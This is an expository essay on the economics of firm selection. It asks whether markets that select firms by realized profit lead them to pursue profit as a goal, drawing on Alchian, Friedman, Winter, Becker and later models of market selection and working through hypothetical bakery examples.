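# Profit as selection criterion and as goal: when does a selected agent aim at what selects it?

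## The question and the distinctions it needs

A company with money for one new project often forecasts the profit of each candidate and chooses the one with the highest figure. A fox eats because it is hungry. Selection has shaped both kinds of behaviour. Firms that keep losing money close, and foxes that raise no young leave no descendants, so today's firms have done well enough to survive and today's foxes descend from others that bred successfully. But the company makes its choice using a written figure that is close to what selection acts on, while nothing in the fox represents its number of descendants.

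The *selection criterion* is the property that decides which members of a population persist or multiply. For organisms it is reproductive success. For firms, economists usually take it to be *realized profit*, which is a firm's actual revenue minus its actual cost, whether the result came from skill or luck. The economists Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), and Milton Friedman, in a 1953 essay, argued that profitable firms survive in markets whatever their managers think, so economists can keep using a theory in which firms maximize profit. Friedman put this as an *as-if claim*, meaning that one can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it maximizes something, whether or not it tries to. Many firms do openly aim at profit, using accounts, targets and bonuses, while organisms do not aim at reproductive success. What makes a selected agent adopt the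 selection criterion as its own goal?

### Causes and goals

Biologists distinguish two kinds of cause for an organism's behaviour. The *proximate cause* is the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. The *ultimate cause* is the history of selection that explains why the mechanism exists. Wilson (2012), in *A tale of two classics*, an essay that compares Friedman's argument with evolutionary biology, illustrates the difference with sunflowers. The ultimate cause of their turning towards the sun is that selection favoured plants that did so, and the proximate cause is a physiological mechanism in each plant. One ultimate cause can also explain many mechanisms. Desert snails, insects, reptiles and birds are often sandy in colour because it hides them from predators and prey, but the mechanism that produces the colour differs between the groups.

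Wilson adds that the proximate explanation "need bear no resemblance to the ultimate", so long as the mechanism reliably produces the adaptive behaviour. But the two can resemble each other. A firm's profit forecast, for example, is part of its proximate mechanism and resembles the ultimate cause, because it estimates the quantity on which competition sorts firms.

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it serves another goal. A *proxy goal* differs from the selection criterion but was correlated with it in the environment where selection took place. The fox's meal is a proxy goal, since well-fed foxes tended to raise more young. A proxy goal can be final or instrumental. A founder may want market share for its own sake, while a sales director may want it because she expects profit to follow. Both have the same proxy goal, but only the sales director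 has a reason to drop it if a larger share stops bringing more profit.

### Four relations to a criterion

An agent's behaviour can score well on a selection criterion, and the agent can represent the criterion, pursue it as a means, or pursue it for its own sake. Writers on firms often conflate these four, so it helps to illustrate each with the same imaginary bakery under different owners.

Marta bakes what her mother baked, charges what feels fair and keeps the takings in a tin. When a railway station opens across the road, her way of running the bakery yields a good realized profit, although nobody in the shop has ever calculated it.

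Marta sells her bakery to a neighbourhood cooperative. The cooperative's bookkeeper forecasts profit every quarter, and whenever the forecast rises much above zero, the members vote to cut the price of bread. The forecast gives the bakery an *explicit representation* of the criterion, meaning a state or document inside the agent that stands for the criterion and guides its choices, but the members use it to keep profit down.

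Ines buys the bakery next, to give her two sons work. Profit is an instrumental goal for her, because a bakery that loses money cannot employ anyone for long. She reads the same forecasts and drops the rye loaf because it loses money.

The last buyer is Victor, who wants profit for its own sake. Few people want money that way. The pattern is easier to find in organizations, where a standing rule may require managers to choose the most profitable course and serve no higher aim.

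In most weeks, Ines and Victor would run the shop in much the same way. Their choices would differ when making a profit and employing the sons no longer go together. If a machine could replace both sons and save money, Victor would buy it and Ines would not. If a rich uncle promised to cover every future loss, Ines could stop watching the margin on rye, but Victor would keep watching it. Records of ordinary trading contain few such cases, so it is hard to tell from outside whether someone's pursuit of profit is final or instrumental.

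The four relations also don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. Pursuit of either kind needs at least a crude representation of profit, but a good score requires neither pursuit nor representation. Victor may forecast badly and go bankrupt while Marta thrives across from her station. Alchian writes of markets in general that their criterion may be independent of how firms make decisions, and even of whether anyone in them is aware of it. Evidence that profitable firms survive is therefore evidence about scores, and inferring what firms want from it requires a further argument.

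### What it means for a firm to have a goal

Marta can want something in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say whether a corporation with ten thousand employees can, and economists have mostly avoided the question. Simon (1991) notes in *Organizations and Markets* that economic theory often takes profit to be the sole objective of firms and their owners. One could check this against the owners' aims, the managers' aims, or the written targets and decision rules by which the firm makes its choices.

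Owners and managers may differ in how much they care about profit, and it is not obvious which group cares more. Machlup's *Theories of the Firm* (1967) sets out three views. On the first, managers pursue several goals where owners would seek only money. On the second, managers identify with the business and pursue only profit, while owners, especially wealthy ones, can afford to give up some profit for other goals. On the third, managers do have other goals, but their training lets them earn more profit than the owners could by running the firm themselves.

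Machlup also collected twelve reasons that other writers had given why a firm might fall short of maximum profit. For example, managers like leisure, they care about their own salaries and prestige, they avoid orders that their subordinates would resent, and some take pride in engineering that is not worth its cost to the firm. He granted that each reason might be real in some circumstances but denied that they mattered much for the theory of prices. He argued that where competition is effective, a tariff on foreign goods will lead domestic firms to produce more, whether or not their managers also take more time off. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about the direction in which prices and output move, but it does not help identify the goals of actual firms. Machlup did not claim that it did. The firm in his theory is a mental construct that links a cause to its effect, and he warned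 readers not to confuse it with a real firm such as General Motors.

Richard Cyert and James March, whose behavioural theory of the firm Machlup reviews, describe the firm as a coalition whose members bargain over five goals: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. On that account, the weight given to profit shifts. Even a clear profit target may not determine what a firm does. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, reports that General Motors calculated a "standard price" for its cars from their cost plus the profit it wanted, but that the prices it finally quoted were generally lower, and only occasionally higher, because the cars had to compete with those of other companies.

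Alchian also warns against a related mistake, confusing a rule of behaviour with a statement of the objective. A firm may adopt the "rule" of charging a price that covers all its costs, but whether it does depends on how many customers buy. He compares treating the objective as a rule to trying to control a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle by hand.

Suppose a chain buys the bakery. Shareholders want payouts, the branch manager wants a bigger branch, and the bonus scheme pays by the loaf. The best evidence of what the firm pursues is the procedure it uses to make choices when these aims conflict, such as whether to keep selling the unprofitable rye loaf. A firm can therefore pursue profit for its own sake, in the sense that its procedure does not treat profit as a means to any further goal, even if everyone who works there treats profit as a means to a wage.

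### Realized profit, expected profit and survival

So far this report has used "profit" to mean several things, and a firm can have one without the others. Alchian's criterion is positive realized profit, which means a firm has to do better than its actual competitors but need not make the largest profit possible. *Expected profit maximization* is a way of choosing in which the firm takes the action with the highest average profit over the possible outcomes. When the consequences stretch over years, it takes the action with the highest expected payouts to its owners, discounted so that later money counts for less. Survival is staying in business.

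Alchian thought that "profit maximization" made no sense as a guide to action when the future is uncertain, because each action then has a range of possible profits. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a narrower spread, he argued, it is nonsensical to ask which is the maximum. Comparing only the averages gives an answer, but it ignores the spread, which can determine who survives.

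Suppose 2,000 bakeries each have $30,000 in the bank. Half open a second shop, with an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $40,000. The other half renovate their ovens for a certain gain of $20,000. Opening a second shop has the higher expected profit, at $30,000. A year later, about 500 of the bakeries that opened one have failed because they could not cover the loss, while all 1,000 renovators are still trading. Selection has favoured renovation if we count surviving firms, but expansion if we count the money they hold. The 500 or so successful expanders have $130,000 each, or about $65 million in total, while the renovators have $50 million. If firms grow out of *retained earnings*, the profit kept in the firm and not paid to its owners, the amount of money may matter more in the long run than the number of firms.

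Machlup saw no conflict between profit and security. He wrote that long-run profit already takes every risk of loss into account, and that it would be silly to call a decision profit-maximizing if it reduced the chance of survival too much. He was writing about how firms adjust to a change in conditions, such as a new tariff, and he treated new ventures separately. He may well be right that the same response serves both profit and security in such adjustments, but a second shop is a new venture, so it falls outside his argument.

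Whether firms aim at what selects them depends on the selection criterion. A family bakery that aims only to be open next year is aiming at the criterion if that criterion is survival, but at a proxy if it is growth in capital. Wilson points out that biologists face the same problem. Someone who assumes that an animal forages to gain the most energy per hour will predict its behaviour wrongly if selection favoured animals that balanced food against the risk of being eaten.

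### The dispute over marginal cost and marginal revenue

The selection argument arose from a dispute about how businessmen set prices and output. In the theory of the firm that economists developed in the 1930s, a firm expands output until *marginal revenue*, the extra revenue from one more unit, equals *marginal cost*, the extra cost of making it. Suppose the bakery sells 100 loaves a day at $5 and has to cut its price by 2 cents to sell one more. The 101st loaf brings in $4.98, but the bakery loses 2 cents on each of the other 100, so its marginal revenue is $2.98. If one more loaf costs $2 to make, baking it adds 98 cents to profit. Marginal revenue falls by 4 cents with each further loaf, so the bakery makes the most profit by baking 125 loaves and selling them at $4.50. A baker who prices by *full cost* doesn't calculate marginal revenue. If she has $150 a day in rent and other overheads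 and normally bakes 100 loaves, she adds $1.50 in overheads to the $2 it costs to make each loaf, then adds 20 per cent to the total and charges $4.20. At that price she sells 140 loaves and makes $158 a day, compared with $162.50 under the marginal rule.

Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, dates the dispute over marginalism from 1939 to about 1955. The Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch opened it with a report that many businessmen priced by full cost, and in 1946 the American economist Richard Lester added doubts about how firms respond to higher wages. Machlup answered both criticisms that year. He argued that a driver overtaking a truck sizes up the situation without calculating speeds and distances, but a theory of overtaking may still use those quantities. Alchian thought both sides missed the point, because if the market selects firms by their results, how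 businessmen reason does not settle whether the theory is right. In remarks quoted by Levallois (2008) in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, he recalled that Lester had thought the theory wrong because businessmen do not reason in its terms, that Machlup had thought it right because they do, and that he wrote his own article in response.

Accounts of how the quarrel ended differ. According to Mongin, most American economists considered it settled in favour of marginal analysis after a 1953 conference where Heflebower presented his report, though Mongin thinks they handled the evidence inconsistently. *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009) gives Friedman's essay a major part in ending the quarrel. Machlup called the result a draw, since marginal analysis stayed in the textbooks while the journals kept publishing rivals to it. We can learn little from these verdicts about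 what firms want. For example, the baker who charges $4.20 has never equated marginal cost with marginal revenue, but she may want profit as much as Victor does.

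## The selection argument in words, and its first critics

### Alchian's argument

Levallois traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. Economists in the 1940s knew that managers lack exact figures for costs and demand, but they usually treated this as a source of small errors around a target. Alchian made a stronger objection, taken from the economist Gerhard Tintner, that "maximize profit" gives no guidance when each action has a distribution of possible profits. A manager can see afterward which action would have earned the most, but she cannot use that fact to choose beforehand. She may still prefer one distribution to another, but that preference reflects her own attitude to risk, which the instruction to maximize profit does not specify.

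Alchian therefore looks at what happens after the choice, when the market keeps the firms with positive realized profits. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. He adds that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to those who carefully gather facts.

To show what selection can do by itself, he imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, although no traveller knew anything about petrol. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. The travellers still moving were only lucky, though an onlooker might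 call them far-sighted.

The example works because every traveller stays on the road he started on. If they all turned at random at every junction, the economist couldn't predict where a car would go next from the fact that it had got this far. It also helps that the stranded travellers are still in their cars when the petrol moves. Bankrupt firms are usually gone, so when market conditions change, firms of the newly suitable type must have survived somewhere, or someone must start new ones.

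The same reasoning gives predictions about firms. Suppose one kind of bakery uses 10 hours of labour and $40 of equipment to make 100 loaves, and another uses 4 hours and $130. At a wage of $15 an hour, both spend $190. If the wage rises to $20, the first kind spends $240 and the second spends $210. Every baker may truthfully tell an interviewer that she has not changed her staffing, but the bakeries that use more labour are now more likely to fail, so the average surviving bakery will use less of it. Alchian thought that the questionnaires of his day could not test the theory, because his prediction is about the make-up of the population, which can change without any single firm changing what it does.

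### The coin-tossing Parisians

Alchian argues that luck can explain even a firm that has lasted a century, using a model from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians form a million pairs and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. Alchian says that a hundred-odd pairs will still be playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand.

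The players can be level only after an even number of tosses. The chance that a pair has never been level during 2*n* tosses equals the number of ways to get *n* heads in 2*n* tosses, divided by the number of possible sequences, 2²ⁿ. For large *n* this is close to 1/√(π*n*). Ten years of play without a day off come to about 105 million tosses, so *n* is about 52.6 million and the chance is about 1 in 12,850. That leaves about 78 of the million pairs. A thousand years is a hundred times as long, which divides the chance by ten and leaves about 8. Alchian's figures are somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

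The formula also shows how luck can look like skill. Half the pairs stop after two tosses, and a new pair has almost no chance of lasting ten years. But a pair that has already lasted ten years has about a 71 per cent chance of lasting ten more, because by then one player usually has a large lead. An observer who met only the old pairs might conclude that they had learned how to survive. Alchian himself concludes that we can infer nothing from a firm's age until we know how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. The argument does not show that real firms last mainly through luck, and Alchian did not say that it did.

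### Imitation, innovation and what Alchian did not claim

Alchian then put foresight back into the model. When businesses cannot tell which action is best, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Customary mark-ups, accounting ratios and advertising policies may have started this way, so a baker who always adds 20 per cent to her costs may be copying someone else's success without knowing why it worked. Copying also protects her from blame, because a failure is easier to excuse if she followed custom than if she tried something new. Some firms innovate on purpose, while others do so by accident when they copy badly. Alchian compared imitation to heredity in biology, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

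He had less faith in trial and error as a way to reach the maximum. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it may have to go down first. Trial and error works even less well if conditions keep changing, because the firm cannot tell whether its profits rose because of its own actions or the changes around it.

Alchian says that he does not deny purposive behaviour. He writes that foresight and motivation are sufficient to give selection something to act on, but not necessary. He also rejects the step from survival to maximization. He objects that equating positive profit with maximum profit under perfect competition hides an important difference behind a very implausible assumption. Success comes from the actions that firms have tried, and the best possible action may not be among them. He thinks economists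 might be going too far if they argued that firms' responses to change would converge on what firms with perfect foresight would have chosen.

Later summaries often attribute a bolder claim to Alchian. Econlib, an online library of economics, says he held that the surviving companies are those whose managers came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, credit him with the insight that firms cannot operate as rational maximizers, but add that selection lets economists model them as if they were. Alchian's article partly supports this reading, since he wanted to keep the economist's tools, but he also wrote that it was not even necessary to suppose that each firm acts as if it had the economist's diagrams. According to Levallois, evolutionary economists now praise the article for reviving their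 approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximization.

### How Enke and Friedman strengthened the claim

Stephen Enke, whom Alchian thanked for his criticism, argued in *On Maximizing Profits* (1951) that if competition is intense enough, a firm must come close to maximizing profit to earn enough to survive in the long run. He concluded that economists can predict firms' behaviour in the aggregate as if every firm knew how to maximize. Suppose the bakeries in a town have costs between $2 and $3 a loaf, including overheads, and bread sells for $3.20, so all of them make money. Then new bakeries open, the efficient ones expand, and the price falls to $2.10. The survival criterion is still positive profit, but now only bakeries within ten cents of the lowest cost can meet it.

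Enke's argument does not cover isolated monopolies, which no rival can force to be efficient. Even in the competitive town, the surviving bakeries come close only to the best method anyone has tried. If a new kind of oven could cut the cost to $1.50 but nobody has bought one, the price can stay near $2 indefinitely.

In his 1953 essay, Friedman mainly argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions do not count against it. For example, one can predict where leaves will be dense on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given its neighbours. Leaves don't seek anything, but more of them grow and survive where there is more sun, which gives the same result. One can also predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he knows the geometry and calculates the angles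 in an instant. He does not do this, but he would not be an expert unless his shots were close to those the calculations would give.

Friedman then claimed that, over a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they were trying to maximize their expected returns and had all the information they needed to succeed. His first reason was natural selection. The immediate cause of a firm's behaviour may be habit, chance or anything else. A firm whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximization prospers and gains the means to expand, while a firm whose behaviour is not loses resources and needs outside money to survive. His second reason, which he thought more important, was that economists had applied the theory to countless problems and the evidence had repeatedly failed to contradict its predictions. He admitted that this record was very hard to document.

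The billiard player wants to sink the ball, which is the goal the theory attributes to him, and lacks only the calculations, whereas the leaf has no goal at all. Friedman's claim about firms would be equally true if managers were like the player or like the leaf, so we can't infer from it which of the two they are like.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls Alchian's version of the argument "much milder" than Friedman's. Part of the difference is that Alchian claimed only that surviving firms do better than their rivals, while Friedman claimed that they do as well as possible. Friedman also made his claim about individual firms, while Alchian made his about the population, where the average can change even if no firm responds. Friedman accepted Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximize realized profit, but he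 replied, only in a footnote, that he meant expected returns, some ranking of the possible outcomes, perhaps by their average. But a firm's survival depends on what it actually earns, so Friedman needs a reason to think that firms with high realized profits are the ones that chose as if they were maximizing expected returns. In the earlier example, the bakeries that opened a second shop chose the higher expected profit, and about half of them failed.

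### Becker's random choosers

Gary Becker, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), asked how much of economics would still hold if people did not maximize anything. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have $12 a week for bread and other food, and each spends a random share of it on bread, with every share from nothing to everything equally likely. The average shopper spends $6 on bread, so together they buy 1,500 loaves if a loaf costs $4 and 1,000 if it costs $6. Demand for bread falls when its price rises, as in textbook economics, even though no shopper has considered the price.

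To rule out the possibility that the fall comes only from the shoppers being poorer, Becker gave them enough extra money to afford their old average purchases at the new price. In this example, each shopper needs a total of $15, because one and a half loaves now cost $9 and the other food still costs $6. The shoppers spend an average of $7.50 on bread and buy 1,250 loaves in total. That is still fewer than before, because the higher price has removed some of the bread-heavy baskets they could once afford and the extra money has added baskets with less bread.

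Becker argued that budgets constrain firms too. A firm cannot keep spending more than it takes in, so even one that picks its output at random must eventually pick from the outputs that do not lose money. When costs rise, some of those outputs start to lose money, and firms' average behaviour changes in the direction the theory of profit maximization predicts.

This supports economists who want to predict the direction of a change without studying anyone's motives. But it weakens Friedman's main evidence for maximization. If random choosers also buy less of a good when its price rises, then a long record of correctly predicting this does not show that people behave as if they were maximizing. Showing that would take predictions on which random choice and maximization differ, such as how much a firm produces or how far its profit falls short of what was possible.

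### Penrose on motives and Koopmans on the missing theory

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the comparison with biology in 1952. She argued that an analogy explains something only if the things compared have enough in common, and that organisms and firms do not, because human intentions are decisive in what firms do. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, shows that she also had a political objection: she thought such analogies gave the growth of large firms an "aura" of naturalness and drew attention away from public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, who compared the growth of a large business to breeding a rose by sacrificing the buds around it. Penrose granted that Alchian avoided the crudities of the nineteenth-century writers who had applied natural selection to society, but she thought the same basic objections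 applied to him.

The political objection is a reason to watch how people use the analogy, but it does not bear on whether unprofitable firms fail. Penrose's complaint about intentions is only partly fair to Alchian, whose model allows for them. He replied in 1953 that he had used biology only to explain his theory, which did not depend on it. This seems right, since his example of travellers running out of petrol works without any comparison to biology.

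Penrose's better argument was about where competition comes from. Organisms compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support. Firms do not breed, and a new firm usually enters a trade because someone expects to make money there. If nobody cared about profit, no entrant would have particular reason to open a bakery in the town where bread sells for $3.20 and costs $2 to make, and the competitive pressure that Enke relied on might never arise. Random entry could eventually bring the price down, but probably much more slowly. So selection by profit may be severe partly because some people seek profit. Not every survivor has to seek it, though, because a few entrants who do can force Marta to bake efficiently or close, whatever she cares about.

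In her own theory of the firm, Penrose made growth depend on the businessman's search for profits. According to Levallois, she later became much less critical of evolutionary thinking and praised its growth in economics. She told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she no longer took human deliberation as given.

Tjalling Koopmans objected to Friedman's use of selection in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957). He argued that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should postulate selection itself, because it leads to maximization only in some circumstances. The resulting theory would be more informative. For example, it would predict that firms come closest to maximizing profit in industries that are easy to enter and hard to survive in, and economists would have to find out which industries these are.

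Friedman's discussion of leaves lends support to Koopmans. Friedman found the explanation that leaves grow where there is sun more attractive than the explanation that they seek it, because the first belongs to a more general theory that has passed more tests. By the same standard, a theory of how markets select firms should be more attractive than the assumption that firms maximize profit, if someone can work that theory out. Nobody had by 1953, so Friedman could fairly point to the lack of a developed alternative.

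### Winter's questions

In his short passage on natural selection, Friedman says little about how it would work. Sidney Winter took this up in his doctoral research at Yale. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), he asked what would make a successful behaviour persist, what would make it spread, and whether it would remain successful when conditions changed.

Persistence is a problem because Friedman allowed a firm's behaviour to have any cause, including chance. Suppose 1,000 bakeries choose each year between a good supplier and one so bad that its customers go bankrupt. If each bakery tosses a coin every January, about 500 fail in the first year. The survivors toss again, and about half of them choose the bad supplier. Selection has removed many bakeries without improving the choices of the rest. If each bakery instead tosses a coin once and then stays with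 its supplier out of habit, all the survivors of the first year keep the good one. Friedman listed habit and chance together, but selection improves the survivors' choices only if they repeat them, as they do by habit and not by a fresh toss each year.

For the selection argument to work, a behaviour that persists in one firm must also become more common. Friedman said that a profitable firm acquires the resources to expand. But its owner may spend the money on a boat instead, and if she does expand, the new branches may not work like the old shop. A baker who gets good bread by tasting every batch cannot do that in ten towns. Imitators can also spread a behaviour, but they have to notice which part of it brought the success. Someone might copy Marta's shop front without noticing that her profits came from its location by the station.

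These two conditions correspond to heredity and reproduction in biology. Winter later developed them with the economist Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The book describes firms that follow decision rules and search for better ones, whereas firms in the standard theory maximize. The rules include *routines*, repeated ways of doing things in a firm that persist and that others can copy. A routine can outlast the manager who introduced it, so it gives the market something stable to select.

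Winter's last question, about changed conditions, matters most for goals. Competition acts on what a firm does in the conditions it actually meets. Two firms may do the same thing for different reasons, and selection cannot favor one over the other until conditions arise in which those reasons lead to different actions.

Suppose Marta and Victor run identical bakeries in different towns, with the same costs and demand as in the earlier pricing example. Victor calculates that the best price is $4.50, Marta charges $4.50 because her mother did, and each makes $162.50 a day. Then the price of flour rises, which raises the cost of making a loaf from $2 to $3.40. Victor recalculates, charges $5.20, sells 90 loaves and makes $12 a day. Marta still charges $4.50 and loses $12.50 a day. While flour was cheap, her habit was exactly as profitable as his calculation, so selection could not have favored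 either baker over the other.

### Hodgson, Vromen and the best reply for Friedman

In a 1994 article, Geoffrey Hodgson revisited Winter's critique, which he thought had seriously damaged Friedman's argument and had been wrongly neglected by economists. His central complaint is that Friedman borrowed the idea of natural selection without an account of inheritance. Unless something in firms lasts and gets passed on, the effects of selection can't accumulate. Hodgson also stressed that even when inheritance works, selection does not generally lead to an optimum. It favours the better of the existing variants, and which variant is better can depend on what other firms do.

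Jack Vromen, a philosopher of economics, examined the argument in *Economic Evolution* (1995) and distinguished selection between firms from learning within them. Either process could make an industry more profitable over time, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Selection occurs when a failing bakery closes and an efficient one takes its customers, while learning occurs when the failing bakery changes its prices and recovers. Both results might fit Friedman's as-if claim, but in the second case something inside the bakery responded to its losses.

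Friedman's best reply is that his critics have described limits he always expected his hypothesis to have. He used the example of falling bodies. The formula for a fall in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Physicists kept the formula and learned where they could use it, and Friedman regarded the description of where a hypothesis works as part of the hypothesis. He could accept everything Winter says about persistence and spread, and conclude that the as-if claim holds in competitive industries with stable habits and fails elsewhere. He could add that he was predicting prices and output, so a few firms run by people like Marta hardly matter. He could also ask his critics for a theory that predicts better.

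I think this reply succeeds as a defence of a tool.

It does leave his claim much weaker. The selection argument was supposed to give a general reason for confidence, but now someone has to check the conditions industry by industry, by studying how firms make decisions and pass on their habits. Friedman had called these inquiries largely irrelevant.

### From the as-if claim to explicit goals

Marta's losses suggest a reply to Friedman's defence. Economists use the theory to predict how firms will respond to new taxes, wages and prices, often within a year or two. Selection between firms with fixed habits may be too slow for that. Suppose a rise in the price of flour leaves half the bakeries in a country charging a price that loses money. Each year a fifth of these close, and bakeries with a suitable price replace them. After five years, about one bakery in six still has the wrong price.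 If nearly all bakeries had changed their prices within months, closures could not explain the change. The bakers must have responded to something, and the most obvious candidate is their profit. So the better the as-if claim predicts quick responses to new conditions, the more reason there is to think many firms really do keep track of profit.

The argument has force, but a firm can respond to losses without maximizing anything. At the new cost of flour, any price between about $4.71 and $5.69 makes money. Marta could notice that the tin is emptying, try a few prices and stop at the first one that fills it again. She would need a crude representation of profit and a wish to stay open, but she wouldn't need to forecast anything or calculate the best price. A baker could also copy a neighbour who has raised her prices and still has a queue. Such imitation can spread a good response faster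 than bankruptcies can, even if the copier never looks at her own accounts.

Keeping track of profit also costs money. If Victor pays an accountant $10 a day for his calculations, he makes $152.50 while flour is cheap, and Marta makes $162.50. When flour becomes expensive, he makes $2 and she loses $12.50. In a market where costs rarely change, selection could favour her habit over his calculation for many years. Some changes are also too hard to foresee for calculation to help much, which is why Alchian expected luck to matter more as uncertainty grew. Explicitly pursuing profit should therefore help most where conditions change often enough to make habits unreliable but remain predictable enough for forecasts to be useful.

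Even there, the advantage does not depend on wanting profit for its own sake. Ines, who runs her bakery to employ her sons, would have raised the price of bread to $5.20 as readily as Victor, because at $4.50 the bakery would eventually have closed and her sons would have lost their jobs. Winter's question about changing conditions gives firms a reason to represent profit and act on that representation, but not to make profit their final goal.

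## Mathematical models of which firms survive

Koopmans wanted economists to replace the assumption of profit maximization with a theory of selection, and since the 1960s several have developed parts of such a theory. They use models to test the *market selection hypothesis* that competition removes firms that do not behave as profit maximizers. The hypothesis holds in some models. In others, maximizers survive alongside firms that follow worse rules, and in one, every maximizer eventually goes bankrupt.

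### Growth from retained earnings

Winter (1971) and Nelson and Winter (1982) studied firms that grow by reinvesting what they earn. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a survey of this literature, explains why profit maximizers win in the 1982 model. In that model, prices stay the same however much the firms produce, and every firm can use the same technology, so one decision rule is the most profitable every year. The firms that follow it grow fastest until they hold almost all the capital.

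Profit-maximizing firms can take a long time to dominate a trade. Suppose bakeries that maximize profit earn 8 per cent a year on their capital, all other bakeries earn 5 per cent, and everyone reinvests everything. If the maximizers start with 1 per cent of the capital in the trade, they hold half of it after about 163 years and 99 per cent after about 326. If the others only break even, the maximizers reach half in about 60 years. In both cases the other bakeries' share eventually becomes negligible, even if none of them closes.

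*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo 2009) models an industry that one firm enters each period, whether or not entry is profitable. Each firm picks an output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its total losses exceed its total profits. Firms also differ in their costs and in how much customers like their products. Each survivor takes some demand from all the others, so as survivors accumulate, prices fall and the less profitable firms start to lose money. Luo proves that if firms are tiny compared with the market and entry is cheap enough, the industry will almost certainly end up containing only firms with nearly the best technology, nearly the most favourable demand and nearly profit-maximizing output.

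Nobody in Luo's model industry considers profit, so the model partly answers Penrose's doubt about where competition would come from if nobody sought profit. It also avoids the problem that selection can only choose among methods firms have tried, because every period brings some chance that a firm enters that is nearly the best in every respect. But the model needs an endless supply of founders who enter at random and mostly lose their money. Where founders are scarce or tend to copy each other, selection has many fewer methods to choose among.

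### When prices respond to growth

Nelson and Winter knew how much depended on fixed prices, and warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) built a model in which the ranking can change. Firms buy inputs in one period and sell output in the next. Each firm has one owner, who divides its revenue between her own consumption and the next period's inputs. She cannot borrow or invest in anyone else's firm. Nothing in the model is random, and owners foresee prices correctly. In this model, a firm maximizes profit if it gets the most revenue it can from the money its owner leaves in it.

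Suppose two firms have owners who discount future consumption at the same rate. One firm maximizes profit. The other never gets more revenue from the same outlay, and repeatedly gets less by at least some fixed proportion. Blume and Easley prove that the second firm's share of capital shrinks to zero, provided it does not become more efficient as it grows. This holds even if the firms are in different industries, because only rates of return matter. But a firm that is the only producer of a good survives however badly it chooses, because the price of its good rises without limit as its output shrinks.

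A wasteful firm can outgrow an efficient one if its owner is more patient and so reinvests more. Say the efficient firm turns each dollar of inputs into $1.20 of revenue and its owner reinvests 90 per cent of that, so its capital grows by 8 per cent. The wasteful firm gets only $1.12, but its owner reinvests 98 per cent, so its capital grows by almost 10 per cent.

Even when every firm maximizes profit, the economy may never reach a steady state. One of Blume and Easley's examples has two goods, say bread and butter, which customers want together. One firm turns a unit of input into 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and its rival turns a unit into 0.001 of bread and 1 of butter. If the bread firm has too much capital, it makes so much bread that the price collapses, and it can afford few inputs for the next period. Bread is then scarce and expensive, so the firm makes a large profit and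 overproduces again. When customers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, these swings continue forever. In one such case, a bread firm that starts with 60 per cent of the capital has 40 per cent a period later, then 81, then 33. The efficient share would be a steady 53 per cent. The owners foresee each swing, but neither can invest in the other's firm.

A second example has four firms. The bread specialist is as before, and the butter specialist now makes 0.05 of bread and 1 of butter from each unit of input. Of the two mixed firms, one makes 0.9 of bread and 0.15 of butter, and the other makes 0.3 of bread and 0.7 of butter. The mixed firms are inefficient, since the specialists together could match the output of either with about 4 to 6 per cent less input. Yet when customers insist strongly enough on having both goods, only the mixed firms survive, probably because a firm that sells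 both loses less when the price of one collapses. In a related case, only the mixed firms exist at first, and an entrepreneur who discovers the bread specialist's technology will lose all her money even if she starts with a third of the economy's capital.

Blume and Easley point out that the example works just as well if the specialists maximize profit and the mixed firms do not. This does not contradict their theorem, because neither specialist does better than the mixed firms in every period. If the specialists merged, so that one owner could divide capital between them, the merged firm would drive out the mixed firms.

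### When investors choose which firms grow

These failures may come from a lack of capital markets, which would let investors move money from the bread firm to the butter firm when bread was about to become too plentiful. Blume and Easley therefore add a market in which owners can lend to each other and invest in any firm. If everyone forecasts correctly, nobody invests in a firm that does not maximize profit, so such firms never operate. The market selection hypothesis is then true, but only because investors have already excluded these firms before selection can begin.

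Investors who forecast badly may fund bad firms, and those firms last as long as their backers have money. Blume and Easley give an example with a third firm that makes only 80 per cent as much as the butter specialist from the same inputs. The first investor always expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly. The second always puts 87.5 per cent of his money into the bread firm and the rest into the wasteful third firm. The first investor takes over the economy only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of its wealth. Otherwise the second investor's choices move prices enough to make the first investor's forecasts wrong too, and the wasteful firm can receive money indefinitely.

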